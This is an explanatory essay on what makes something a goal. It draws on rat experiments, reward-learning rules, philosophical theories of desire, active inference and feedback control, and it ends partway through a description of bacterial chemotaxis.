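# What makes something a goal that can direct action: psychological and biological mechanisms

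## What is a goal, and what is it not?

A goal is an outcome that an agent represents, or encodes in some other way, when that encoding guides the agent's actions towards bringing the outcome about. An agent is anything that acts, such as an animal, a person or, in some theories, a machine. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what the encoding consists of and how it controls movement. Many other states affect behaviour without being goals. For example, fatigue slows an animal down, a tic jerks its muscles, and habit takes it along a familiar route.

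Much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. In a simple case, an experimenter puts a rat that has gone without water for a day in a box with a lever, and each press releases a little water into a cup. The rat presses, drinks and presses again. "The rat presses because it wants water" is a fair description, but it doesn't distinguish between the shortage of water in the rat's body, the urge to drink, the rat's representation of the water, the expectation that pressing brings water, and the reward that follows the press.

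### Deficit, urge and outcome

The shortage of water is a need, which is a present or predicted shortfall of something the body must keep within bounds. The rat's blood and tissues would still be short of water if the rat were asleep. The urge to drink is a motive, which is a state that pushes an agent towards or away from something. Older psychology often used "drive" for a motive that arises from a need, which made needs and motives easy to confuse.

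A need normally produces the motive to meet it. As the body loses water, the blood becomes more concentrated, which makes neurons in the subfornical organ, a small brain structure with direct access to the blood, fire faster. In *TMEM63B channel is the osmosensor required for thirst drive of interoceptive neurons*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2024) separated the need from the motive in mice. When they artificially activated these neurons, mice that had already drunk their fill drank voraciously. When they silenced the neurons in dehydrated mice, the mice stopped drinking water. After 24 hours without water, mice that lacked TMEM63B, the channel through which the neurons detect concentrated blood, drank about half as much as normal mice. The artificial urge can be very strong. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, mice licked 508 times on average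 while researchers stimulated their thirst neurons, compared with 3 times for control animals.

A deficit that the brain fails to detect is a mere state. It affects the body, and perhaps even behaviour, but does not itself set a goal. Fatigue is also a mere state. It may make the rat press more slowly, but it does not make pressing slowly the rat's goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses the similar example of a stutter to show that a tendency to do something is not enough for a desire to do it. Philosophers still dispute whether desire consists in some richer tendency to act, in pleasure, in seeing something as good, or in something else.

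Thirst can motivate a rat without making a particular drink its goal. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* (Burton and Balleine, 2022) describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain. One action earned food pellets and the other earned a sugar solution. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry. The rats turned at once to the action that earned the solution only if they had first had a chance to drink it while thirsty. They already had a motive, and presumably knew which action earned the solution, but the solution became a goal only after they learned, by drinking it, that it was worth having when thirsty.

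Goals can also direct action when the related motive is absent. *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control* gives the example of going to a fancy restaurant. This goal is obviously related to hunger, but it can lead a person to look for the restaurant even when they are not hungry.

### What the rat has to know

A rat whose goal is water also needs some expectation about how to get it. Psychologists commonly require both the goal and the expectation before they call an action goal-directed. *GOALIATH* (Hommel, 2021) describes Heyes and Dickinson's version, in which the agent must show knowledge of the relation between its behaviour and the outcome (the belief criterion) and some sort of wanting for that outcome (the desire criterion). A rat that knows a lever delivers water will leave it alone if it doesn't want water. A thirsty rat that has never seen a lever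 may press one by accident, but this isn't yet goal-directed because the rat hasn't learned that pressing delivers water.

The expectation and the goal can change separately. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat this as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. In their example, a person who wants to avoid injury learns that stretching helps and adds it to their training, while their goal stays the same. Likewise, if the experimenter disconnects the lever and makes the chain release water, the rat needs a new expectation but can keep its old goal. A habit lacks this flexibility because the situation triggers the response regardless of what it will now bring.

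A goal also differs from the behaviour that serves it, because goals can be combined sensibly even when the movements they produce cannot. In another of Abel and Ho's examples, a rat has one route that takes in a large piece of cheese and a small blue one, and another route that takes in the large piece and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the large piece, past both of the small ones. Combining the two goals and then planning a new route lets the rat collect all three pieces.

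Some psychologists have denied that any of this requires an inner state that deserves to be called a goal. *On Having a Goal* (Ramnerö and Törneke, 2014) contrasts a standard cognitive definition, that a goal is a representation of a future object that the organism is committed to approach or avoid, with the view of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner. Skinner held that talking about goals is only a short way of talking about past consequences. A man who says he is looking for his glasses is reporting, roughly, that when he did this before, he found them. On this view, the rat presses because pressing has brought water, and the future plays no part. Ramnerö and Törneke, who write from within the behaviourist tradition, see problems with both views. People pursue world peace, though nobody has experienced anything like it, so past consequences do not obviously explain the pursuit. But the future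 does not yet exist, so it is odd to describe a goal as a representation of it. The second problem looks less serious if the rat's pressing is caused by a present state inside the rat that is about water but does not depend on the water having arrived.

We need evidence to tell whether a rat has a goal. Hommel describes a film by Heider and Simmel in which geometric shapes move around. Viewers readily attributed motives to the shapes and made up a story about them. People watching a rat may do the same, and the goal they describe may exist mainly in their own minds.

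### Reward, value and prediction error

When the water arrives, the rat receives a reward. In the technical sense, a reward is an event that strengthens the behaviour or expectation that led to it, whether or not it is pleasant. This definition covers two kinds of feedback that Burton and Balleine name separately. They reserve "reward" for feedback that strengthens the link between an action and its outcome, and use "reinforcement" for feedback that strengthens the link between a stimulus and a response.

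Value is the amount of future reward an agent can expect from a state, an option or an action. The water in the cup is a reward, while the lever has value because pressing it tends to produce water. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation, such as "press when the lever is present". These terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn what to do from a numerical reward. In the *Preface to the Second Edition* of their textbook on the subject, Sutton and Barto trace their work to the ideas of Harry Klopf, a scientist who thought his contemporaries overemphasised systems that seek an equilibrium. Klopf argued that systems that try to maximise something are different in kind and essential to understanding important aspects of natural intelligence.

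The simplest learning rule shows how an agent could acquire a value from experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. The learning rate is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far each error moves the estimate. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* explains that the rule works because it raises an estimate that was too low, lowers one that was too high, and leaves a correct one unchanged.

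In this example, the rat has no expectation about the lever at first, so the lever's value starts at 0. Each delivery of water counts as a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.2.

| Press | Old value | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.488 |

Each increase in value is four-fifths the size of the one before, because the prediction error shrinks by a fifth with each rewarded press. After ten presses the value is about 0.89, and it continues to approach 1. If the fourth press brings nothing, the reward is 0, the prediction error is −0.488 and the value drops to about 0.39. Faster learning makes the estimate more sensitive to chance outcomes. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rat would have reached 0.875 after three presses, but a single failure would then have cut the value in half.

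Psychologists call this the Rescorla-Wagner rule. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* calls it the cornerstone of modern associative learning theory, while acknowledging crucial shortcomings. One limitation that matters for the study of goals is that the learned value can rank the lever above an alternative but does not identify the outcome the lever brings. A hungry rat that earned food on the same schedule, with food also counted as 1, would reach the same value of 0.488 as a rat that earned water.

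The units are arbitrary too. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. Such numbers get their meaning from the preferences they represent, and two scales can assign very different numbers to the same options while ranking them identically.

### Three jobs that a reward signal might do

Scientists often define reward by several effects at once. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* defines rewards as objects or events that generate approach and consumption, produce learning, represent good outcomes of economic decisions, and engage positive emotions. Water may do all of this for a thirsty rat. But two people arguing about whether reward explains the rat's behaviour can easily misunderstand each other if one is thinking of learning and the other of choice or pleasure.

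A reward signal may *train* the agent's preferences. In the learning rule above, the reward enters the calculation after the press and changes the value that the rat carries into the next trial. This can happen without the rat thinking about reward or representing it in any way. Many neuroscientists think signals carried by the brain chemical dopamine do this training.

Reward may instead supply the *scale* on which the agent compares options at the moment of choice. *Human orbitofrontal cortex signals decision outcomes to sensory cortex during behavioral adaptations* keeps learning and choosing apart in its model of human decisions. The learning rule updates the values, and a separate "softmax" rule turns them into probabilities:

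probability of pressing = exp(β × value of pressing) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The parameter β controls how closely choice follows value. If the lever has a value of 0.488 and the chain a value of 0.2, the rat chooses at random when β is 0, presses the lever about 81 per cent of the time when β is 5, and almost always presses it when β is very large. This holds whether the values come from past rewards, instinct or, in a person, reasoning. Training by reward also doesn't guarantee that choice works by comparing numbers, since thirst might simply suppress hunger.

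Finally, reward may be what the agent *seeks*. If the reward a rat seeks is the water, then "reward" is another name for the goal already under discussion. The claim is stronger if "reward" means the internal signal that water triggers. Water is then only a means to that signal, and a rat that knew how to get the signal without water should be willing to do so.

Textbooks switch between these roles without much harm. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, describes rewards as numbers that the agent "seeks to maximize", as the signal that defines the agent's goal, and as the designer's way of communicating what the agent should achieve. All three descriptions can be true of a mathematical model because the designer stipulates the task. The chapter places the reward outside the agent because the agent cannot change it at will, but grants that animals presumably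 compute their rewards inside their own bodies. Nobody has stipulated a task for a rat, so each of the three descriptions becomes a separate claim about the animal.

### Two accounts of directed behaviour

A thirsty rat usually has other needs and concerns too, such as hunger, tiredness or wariness of an unfamiliar smell, but it cannot act on all of them at once. Theorists broadly agree on this but differ over how so many influences come to direct a single course of action.

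On the reward-signal account, directed behaviour is best explained by one scalar signal, a single number at each moment, that trains the agent, ranks its options or is itself what the agent seeks. The most ambitious version is the reward hypothesis in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of such a signal over time. One signal can cover several concerns. The chapter describes a robot that collects empty cans and must also keep its battery from running flat. It receives +1 for each can and −3 each time it has to be rescued with a dead battery, so it can learn when to search and when to recharge. In an animal, hunger and thirst would change how rewarding food and water are. *A biased activation theory of the cognitive and attentional modulation of emotion* offers a biological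 version, in which a stimulus becomes a goal for action once the brain has decoded it as a reward or a punishment. The animal can then use any action that obtains the reward or avoids the punishment. The account is appealing because a single quantity could explain how animals learn, how they trade one thing off against another, and how they come to pursue things, such as money, that their ancestors never needed.

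On the competing-preferences account, directed behaviour is best explained by many partly independent motives competing to control action. A rat's thirst might favour pressing a lever, its hunger pulling a chain, and its fear staying in the corner of the box, and what the rat does depends on which motive wins. Burton and Balleine describe separate motivational states for nutrients and fluids, with evidence of direct inhibitory connections between them, although they also describe a system of positive feeling that both food and water engage. In Hommel's version for human action, biological drives, acquired needs such as achievement or affiliation, and short-term aims such as following an experimenter's instructions all supply criteria for selecting an action. Stored representations of possible actions and their effects compete, and the one that best matches the criteria wins. Reward may train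 each motive on this account, but the motives need not all serve a single total of reward. The account is appealing because it starts from systems that biologists can study one at a time, and because it makes inconsistent behaviour unsurprising. In Hommel's theory, an action is a compromise between demands with different origins and timescales, so it may not be coherent or rational.

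## What makes a state of mind a motive rather than a belief or a tic?

A thirsty rat's urge to drink and its expectation that pressing a lever brings water both help cause it to press, but only the urge is a motive. A tic may also move the rat's paw, but a tic isn't a motive either. Philosophers have mostly approached these differences by asking what a desire is. The most widely held theory defines desire by what it disposes an agent to do.

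### Desire as a disposition to act

The simple action-based theory holds that to desire p, where p is some state of affairs, is to be disposed to act so as to bring about p. A disposition is a tendency that shows itself under the right conditions, so a glass is fragile even when nobody is dropping it. The theory refers to dispositions because someone can want a thing without trying to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a mango when she has run out of them and isn't willing to go shopping. She would try to get one if it were more convenient.

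As the earlier example of a stutter shows, this simple version wrongly implies that a woman who tends to stutter wants to do so. On the refined version, to desire p is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring about p. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, is closely associated with this approach. Under Robert Stalnaker's similar 1984 definition, a person who desires p tends to act in ways that would bring about p if her beliefs were true. So someone who mistakes salt for sugar and puts it in her tea still wants sweet tea, because her action would have sweetened the tea if she had been right. The refined version also correctly implies that the stutterer doesn't want to stutter, since believing that talking faster would make her stutter wouldn't lead her to talk faster.

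Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player is a problem for the refined version. The player believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought makes him nervous, and his nerves make him serve that way. He is now disposed to do something he believes will bring about a double fault, but he doesn't want to double-fault.

A defender of the refined theory could point to the word "whatever", since the player knows other ways to lose the point, such as stepping over the baseline on both serves, and has no tendency to use them. A real desire to double-fault would presumably extend to those methods too. But a strict reading of "whatever" excludes some genuine desires. In an example from Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), Millie wants to drink milk, believes that the only milk available is spoiled, and has no disposition to drink it. One could reply that she has a weak disposition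 to drink the spoiled milk, but her disgust outweighs it. If she doesn't, the theory has to allow desires that are selective about means without implying that the tennis player wants to double-fault. And a sufficiently nervous player might commit every fault he thought of, which would satisfy even the strict reading. The underlying problem seems to be that the player's belief just frightens him, whereas an agent normally uses its beliefs to find a way to get what it wants.

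Warren Quinn's Radio Man turns on every radio he comes across. As Pober describes him in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), he gets no pleasure from this and can offer no reason for it. In Graham Oddie's version, from his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), a demon has put a chip in the man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. He dislikes the noise, would be just as happy if radios did not exist, and doesn't want more of them nearby. The case is a problem for both versions of the theory. Adding belief doesn't help here as it did with the stutterer, because Radio Man's behaviour already depends on what he believes.

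How strong a counterexample Radio Man is depends on how flexible he is. If he only flips switches within reach, he has something like an elaborate tic, and he arguably lacks the disposition to do *whatever* he believes will get radios playing. If he also changes flat batteries, mends broken wires and looks for silent radios in the next room, he clearly meets the refined definition. He also has a goal, since something in him encodes an outcome and adjusts his actions to bring it about. But he may still see no point in turning on radios and wish he could stop. If Quinn is right that such a man doesn't desire what he pursues, then an agent can have a goal without wanting it in the full sense.

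Acting from duty gives another reason to doubt that a disposition to act is enough for desire. Several philosophers, including John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon, hold that judging something good or obligatory can move a person to act without any prior desire. Someone who visits a tedious relative purely from duty is disposed to do what she thinks will get her there. If these philosophers are right, duty and desire are different kinds of motive, but the action-based theory counts her sense of duty as a desire.

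### Desires that no action could serve

The cases so far suggest that the theory implies desires where there are none. It may also exclude some real ones. A person might want never to have been born, or want pi to be a rational number. She might also want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. Lobbying would work against this desire, since she doesn't want to succeed through lobbying.

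Defenders of the theory can classify these attitudes as wishes rather than desires. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) raises a difficulty for this reply. A desire may look whimsical because it is impossible to realise, but concern for others can make such a desire serious. Someone who hears that a ship sank last night may desperately want her brother to have missed it. She can no longer affect whether he did, but it would be odd to say that her desire is only a wish just because the ship has already sailed.

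Defenders of the action-based theory can instead look for a hidden disposition to act. *Are there passive desires?* (Wall, 2009) examines cases such as a parent's desire that her child pass her exams on her own. Such desires seem absurd on the theory, because they would dispose the parent to act and so to prevent what she wants. Wall argues that the conflict disappears when we look more closely at what these desires are for and when people ascribe them. For instance, the parent may keep her distance while the child studies, which helps the child pass on her own. This reply is less convincing for the desire about pi. One could say that the person would change pi if she believed she could, but it is hard to see why her present desire should consist in what she would do if she were that confused.

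Galen Strawson went further and imagined creatures that could never act but would feel pleasure or displeasure at what happened around them. He thought they would have desires, which led him to a pleasure-based theory of desire. The dispute matters less for goals. A longing for pi to be rational can't select or adjust any action, so it isn't a goal even if it is a desire. The action-based theory could therefore be wrong about desire in general but close to right about the motives that give agents their goals.

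### Direction of fit

Many philosophers explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their "direction of fit". The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if the shopping list doesn't match the basket, the shopper should change what is in the basket, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match, he should change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list and desires are like the shopping list. Lauria and Deonna (2017) explain in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* that it would be inappropriate to change the world to fit a belief, and wrong to drop a desire merely because it is frustrated.

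Smith used this idea to argue for the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which holds that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Roughly, he argued that anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit. He took desires to be the only such states and concluded that every motivating reason includes a desire. If he is right, every goal would involve a desire, and beliefs could only help an agent pursue it. But the argument depends on being able to say what "must fit" means.

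Smith proposes that beliefs and desires differ in how they respond to evidence. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive the perception and disposes the person to bring about p. If I see that the fridge is empty, I stop believing there is milk in it, but if I want there to be milk in it, I still want that and go to the shop.

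A "perception that not-p" is hard to define without going in a circle. If it is a state that is supposed to match the world, Smith has explained belief's direction of fit using a state that already has that direction of fit. If it is just an appearance, beliefs often survive it. People who know the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, still believe that the lines are equal. Desires, meanwhile, don't always endure. A buyer may lose interest in a house on learning that someone else has bought it.

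Lloyd Humberstone tried to explain direction of fit through a person's intentions about their own states. Roughly, someone who believes p intends not to believe it unless it is true, whereas someone who desires p intends p to become true, given that they desire it. This helps explain why we criticise a person who knowingly keeps a false belief. But the world is also supposed to fit an intention, so Humberstone seems to have relied on the notion he was explaining. It also isn't clear that a rat has any intentions about its own beliefs.

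*Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) raises an objection to Humberstone that resembles a standard objection to Smith, and proposes that direction of fit is normative, meaning that beliefs ought to conform to the world and the world ought to conform to desires. This avoids the circle if we can understand "ought" independently, but it is strange to think that the world ought to conform to someone's desire to ruin a neighbour. A causal version avoids "ought" by holding that the world tends to cause true beliefs, while desires tend to cause the world to satisfy them. But this brings back the disposition to act, so it can't independently support the action-based theory. Philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

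### Desires as states with a biological function

In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau offered another way to improve the action-based theory. They characterized a desire by its function, which may differ from what it disposes the agent to do. A heart's function is to pump blood, even though it also makes a noise and even if disease stops it from pumping. On the usual account of biological function, this is because pumping blood helped ancestors survive and so explains why animals still have hearts. Similarly, the function of a desire for water is to get the animal to drink, even if the animal is too weak to move.

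The functional theory gives a good answer to Stampe. The tennis player's belief causes a double fault, but causing double faults is not the function of such beliefs. Beliefs presumably function to keep track of the world, and the serve goes wrong because nerves have interfered. The theory also doesn't need to decide how many other ways of faulting the player would use.

The theory's answer to Quinn is weaker. The chip in Radio Man's brain has no evolutionary history, so his disposition has no biological function and the theory can deny that he desires anything. That conclusion seems right, but not for this reason. If turning on some radio-like device had helped his ancestors survive, and he had inherited the disposition from them, the theory would count it as a desire, even though he would find turning on radios just as pointless. Quinn's complaint was about how things are for Radio Man now,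 and a different ancestry wouldn't change that.

Desires that no ancestor had are also a challenge for the theory. The encyclopedia's example is Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to win for its own sake, though evolution never selected anything for making ice hockey teams win. A defender can say that evolution gave people a general system for forming desires and acting on them, and that each new desire gets its function from that system. This is plausible, but most of the explanation then depends on how the system works. The theory also doesn't help with people who act from a sense of duty, because judging something to be good may also have the function of moving people to act.

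### Motives as appearances of goodness

Radio Man seems to lack a sense that his behaviour is worthwhile. Good-based theories treat such a sense as the essence of desire. Oddie contrasts Radio Man with Radiowoman, who turns on just as many radios but to whom a playing radio seems good. The prospect attracts her and hearing the sound satisfies her, which makes her behaviour intelligible in a way that his isn't.

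On the simplest good-based theory, wanting something is believing that it is good. This fits many ordinary cases. A parent's judgment that it would be good to go to a school meeting, for example, often seems enough to motivate her to go. But people can want things they believe are bad, such as another cigarette, and they can fail to want things they believe are good.

David Lewis argued that there is also a conflict with decision theory. He considered the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as strongly as she believes it to be good. In the standard theory, the strength of her desire for an option is the average value of the possibilities in which she gets it, weighted by how likely each would be if she got it. A small example brings out the conflict. Let A be "I go to the meeting" and let G be "going would be good". Suppose going has a value of 1 if G is true and 0 if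 it is false, and that the parent starts with these probabilities:

| Possibility | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| A and not G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not A and G | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not A and not G | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, her belief in G has a strength of 1/2. Her desire to go also has a strength of 1/2, because going is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. So far the thesis holds. Then she learns that at least one of A and G is true, which eliminates the bottom row. Her belief in G rises to 2/3. But both possibilities in which she goes remain, and they are still equally likely, so her desire to go is still 1/2. Her belief and desire now differ in strength, even though she was rational throughout.

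Huw Price proposed changing the thesis so that the desire for A matches the probability of G given that A is true, which in this example is 1/2 both before and after the news. John Broome and others have questioned whether decision theory captures the right notions of desire and goodness. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, observes that most critics accept Lewis's argument as sound and try to limit its implications, but argues that it is unsound because it relies on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false. Even if the argument is sound, it rules out only an exact match between two numbers, and does not show that judgements of goodness never motivate anyone.

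Stampe and Oddie avoid the argument by denying that desires are beliefs. They hold that to desire something is for it to *appear* good. An appearance can persist when a person knows better, as with the unequal-looking lines, so a smoker can want a cigarette while believing smoking it would be bad. The theory is also meant to explain why desires seem to give people reasons to act. If Radiowoman perceives something good about a playing radio, she has some reason to turn it on. Oddie accepts that an appearance of goodness can be an illusion, and that if a demon gave her this desire, her reason may disappear once she finds out where the appearance came from. She would still be motivated, which suggests that a state can work as a motive whether or not it provides a good reason.

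Animals are a more serious problem for the view that desiring something involves representing it as good. Rats want to get away from cats and to be around other rats, but they don't seem to have a concept of goodness, and it isn't obvious that they have anything like a perception of it. If rats can desire things without representing them as good, people presumably can too.

A defender of the theory could say that appearing good doesn't require a concept. The thirsty rats described earlier pursued a sugar solution only after they had tasted it while thirsty, and perhaps its value appeared to them through the taste. But the results would fit equally well if tasting the solution changed a stored value without making anything seem good to the rat. And if "seeming good" only means attracting the animal, the theory is hard to distinguish from the view that the rat has a motive.

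### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, a theory of the brain, also challenges the distinction between beliefs and desires. It is one of the predictive processing theories, which hold that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the mismatch between prediction and input. It can do this by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. On this view, a person who reaches for a mug predicts the sensations of already holding it, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is correct. Likewise, a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects not to be hungry in the future and so expects itself to press.

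Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that some leading versions of this theory remove the distinction between beliefs and desires, which psychology needs. A single state can't represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding the mug. Predictive theorists answer with "precision", the weight that the brain gives to a prediction or to incoming evidence. When the prediction has enough weight, the arm moves and the prediction doesn't change. But giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the senses, so the brain should largely ignore evidence about where the hand is until it arrives. Yet people can monitor a reach while it is happening and correct it when something unexpectedly disturbs it.

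Yon and colleagues also point to cases in which people's expectations and urges conflict. Some people with addictions expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel a strong compulsion to take it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases are hard to explain if the urge is just another expectation.

Colin Klein raises a related problem about learning. For the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" to make an agent act, the agent must keep it even after a long period of thirst. But the agent should abandon it on learning that the water is contaminated. The prediction could include an exception for contaminated water, but it would then need exceptions for practically every situation the agent might meet. An agent whose desires are separate from its beliefs can stop preferring the water and leave its other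 beliefs unchanged.

Andy Clark, one of the main defenders of predictive processing, accepts that *Beyond desire* (2020) gives the roles of belief and desire to a single construct, but he doesn't think this loses anything important. He describes desires as webs of predictions over different timescales, including predictions of what the agent would observe if it acted. The precision of these predictions determines how strongly they motivate. This shows how a prediction could cause action, but it is less clear that it solves Klein's problem, because something still has to set the precision high when the water is clean and low when it isn't.

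Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), reply that critics and defenders have both run together two different theories. In the older theory, an agent has stubbornly optimistic predictions, such as that its stomach will be full, and acts to make them true. They think that the objections to this version are serious. In a newer theory, which dates from 2015, the agent compares possible policies by a quantity called expected free energy:

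expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

A lower total is better. Ambiguity is roughly the uncertainty that a policy would leave unresolved, so this term favours exploration. Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts under the policy and the outcomes it prefers. The agent stores its preferences as a probability distribution, which is why theorists sometimes call them beliefs. For instance, an agent that prefers red to blue might assign 0.9 to seeing red and 0.1 to seeing blue. On the usual measure of risk, a policy certain to lead to red scores −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and one certain to lead to blue scores −ln 0.1, or about 2.30. If the policies are otherwise equal, the agent chooses red.

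The 0.9 represents a preference, not a forecast. Junker and colleagues imagine that this agent explores its surroundings and finds only blue. It stores what it learns separately from its preferences, so it comes to expect blue everywhere while still preferring red. In the same way, it can represent its hand as being by its side and prefer it to be on the mug. It has states that work like beliefs and states that work like desires, even though both are probability distributions. We can tell them apart without the metaphor of direction of fit, because observations revise the belief-like probabilities, while the agent uses the desire-like ones to rank its possible actions.

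The reply answers some of the objections better than others. An agent of this kind could expect a drug to be unpleasant and still prefer to take it, although the model doesn't explain why anyone would have that preference. Compulsions are harder to account for because the agent selects policies by their expected outcomes, so it has no reason to choose an act that it expects to achieve nothing. The theorist could make performing the act a preferred outcome, but this would describe the compulsion without explaining it.

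The distinction also depends on how the agent learns its preferences. Noor Sajid and colleagues built a model in which an agent comes to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. In their simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than the goal state learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor to an Italian village who chooses dishes at random, notices that he has eaten spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that spaghetti is his favourite. His preferences and expectations converge because they follow the same evidence, so it is hard to see how he could like one thing and expect another. To keep them apart, the theory needs a separate way of learning what is worth pursuing. Yon and colleagues had anticipated such a change and said they would welcome it, but they pointed out that predictive processing would then no longer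 explain the whole mind by error reduction alone.

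## Does a thermostat or a bacterium have a goal?

A room thermostat has no desires in the ordinary sense, but its setting has something like a desire's direction of fit. When the room is colder than the setting, the thermostat warms the room instead of lowering the setting. Engineers call this kind of control negative feedback, and some theorists have thought it explains what purposes are.

### Steering by error

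Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees. A sensor measures the temperature of the room, and the device in effect subtracts this from the setting to get an error. If the room is at 16 degrees, the error is 4 degrees and the heating comes on. As the room warms, the error shrinks, and at 20 degrees the heating goes off. Heat then leaks out through the walls until the error returns and the heating comes on again. This feedback is negative because each correction opposes the error that produced it. The 20-degree setting is a set point, the level of a variable that a feedback system acts to restore.

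Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, applied this idea to both animals and machines. They classified behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, and called it purposeful if the observer may interpret it as directed towards some final condition. A torpedo that seeks its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because its hands aren't moving towards any final condition. They reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by error, meaning the difference between the object's present state and the final one.

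As with the rat's lever-pressing, no future event has to cause the torpedo to turn. It turns because of the current angle between its course and its target, and it would turn the same way even if it were going to miss.

Rosenblueth and colleagues also used the theory to suggest how purposeful behaviour can go wrong. Imagine a device that can both heat and cool a room, with a target of 20 degrees. Every ten minutes it changes the temperature by half the error it last measured. Starting from 16 degrees, the room goes to 18, 19 and 19.5. If the device changes the temperature by two and a half times the error, the room goes to 26, 11 and 33.5, in ever larger swings. The researchers noticed a similar pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. When these patients carry a glass of water to their mouths, the hand swings more and more widely and the water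 spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in voluntary movement.

Some purposeful behaviour is less like a thermostat's. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for new information about the frog to alter the strike. Rosenblueth and colleagues accepted this, and required only that signals from the goal direct the behaviour at some time. Okasha (2022) raises a harder case in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, where a salmon swims home to a stream that has dried up. The stream can't send signals, but getting there still seems to be the salmon's goal.

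The thermostat suggests a solution, because its error is measured against a setting inside the device and doesn't depend on a warm room existing anywhere. If the salmon has some inner record of its stream, it can swim towards a stream that no longer exists. But then the inner record determines what the goal is, and feedback only helps the salmon reach it. Okasha thinks an inner representation of the end state is the most promising candidate for what goal-directed processes have in common. He is less sure that it covers everything biologists have called goal-directed, such as a tadpole developing into a frog.

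### Persistence, plasticity and a ball in a bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel and others tried to define goal-directedness without relying on any particular mechanism. Tugby's *Teleology* explains their two main criteria. A system is *plastic* if it can reach the same end by different routes or from different starting points, and *persistent* if it corrects for disturbances to stay on course. The human body meets both criteria when it keeps its temperature near 37°C, since it can start too hot or too cold and can respond by sweating or shivering.

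An experimenter can test for both without knowing what is inside the system. Tests can also show which of several possible ends a system is tracking. Okasha discusses Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright thought their goal was to keep the light around them constant, because experimenters can change their movements with artificial light. But he thought the behaviour's function was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is probably something else associated with light, such as avoiding predators. On either view, what a behaviour tracks can differ from what makes it useful.

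The standard objection is that a ball in a bowl also seems to meet the criteria, yet most people would deny that it has a goal. The ball rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and rolls back if someone pushes it.

Nagel replied by adding a condition that the relevant parts of the system must be able to vary independently. His example was the governor of a steam engine, whose spinning arms spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the flow of steam. If an engineer disconnects the governor, the arms can be in any position at any engine speed. The ball fails this condition because the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that restores it, so the two can't vary independently. Okasha calls the condition somewhat obscure. A simpler option is to require negative feedback, which excludes the ball because it has no sensor and doesn't adjust anything in response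 to its position.

One could also accept that the ball is goal-directed, but only slightly. Tugby points out that Nagel already treated persistence and plasticity as matters of degree. The ball compensates for a narrow range of disturbances and won't return if someone lifts it out of the bowl, while a homing missile can compensate for many more disturbances. This reply is consistent, but it makes "goal" much less useful for distinguishing what the rat does from what the ball does.

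### How a bacterium finds food

*Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, has more internal machinery than a ball. It swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a fairly straight line, a movement biologists call a run. When one or more filaments reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a roughly random direction. In a uniform liquid, a run lasts about a second and the cell wanders in no particular direction.

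The bacterium moves toward food by delaying its next tumble, because it can't aim itself. Receptors on its surface bind attractants such as the amino acid aspartate. The cell is too small to rely on comparing the concentration at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time, roughly the last second against the few seconds before. If the concentration is rising, the cell tumbles less often, so its runs last longer. If it is falling, the cell tumbles about as often as it would in a uniform liquid.

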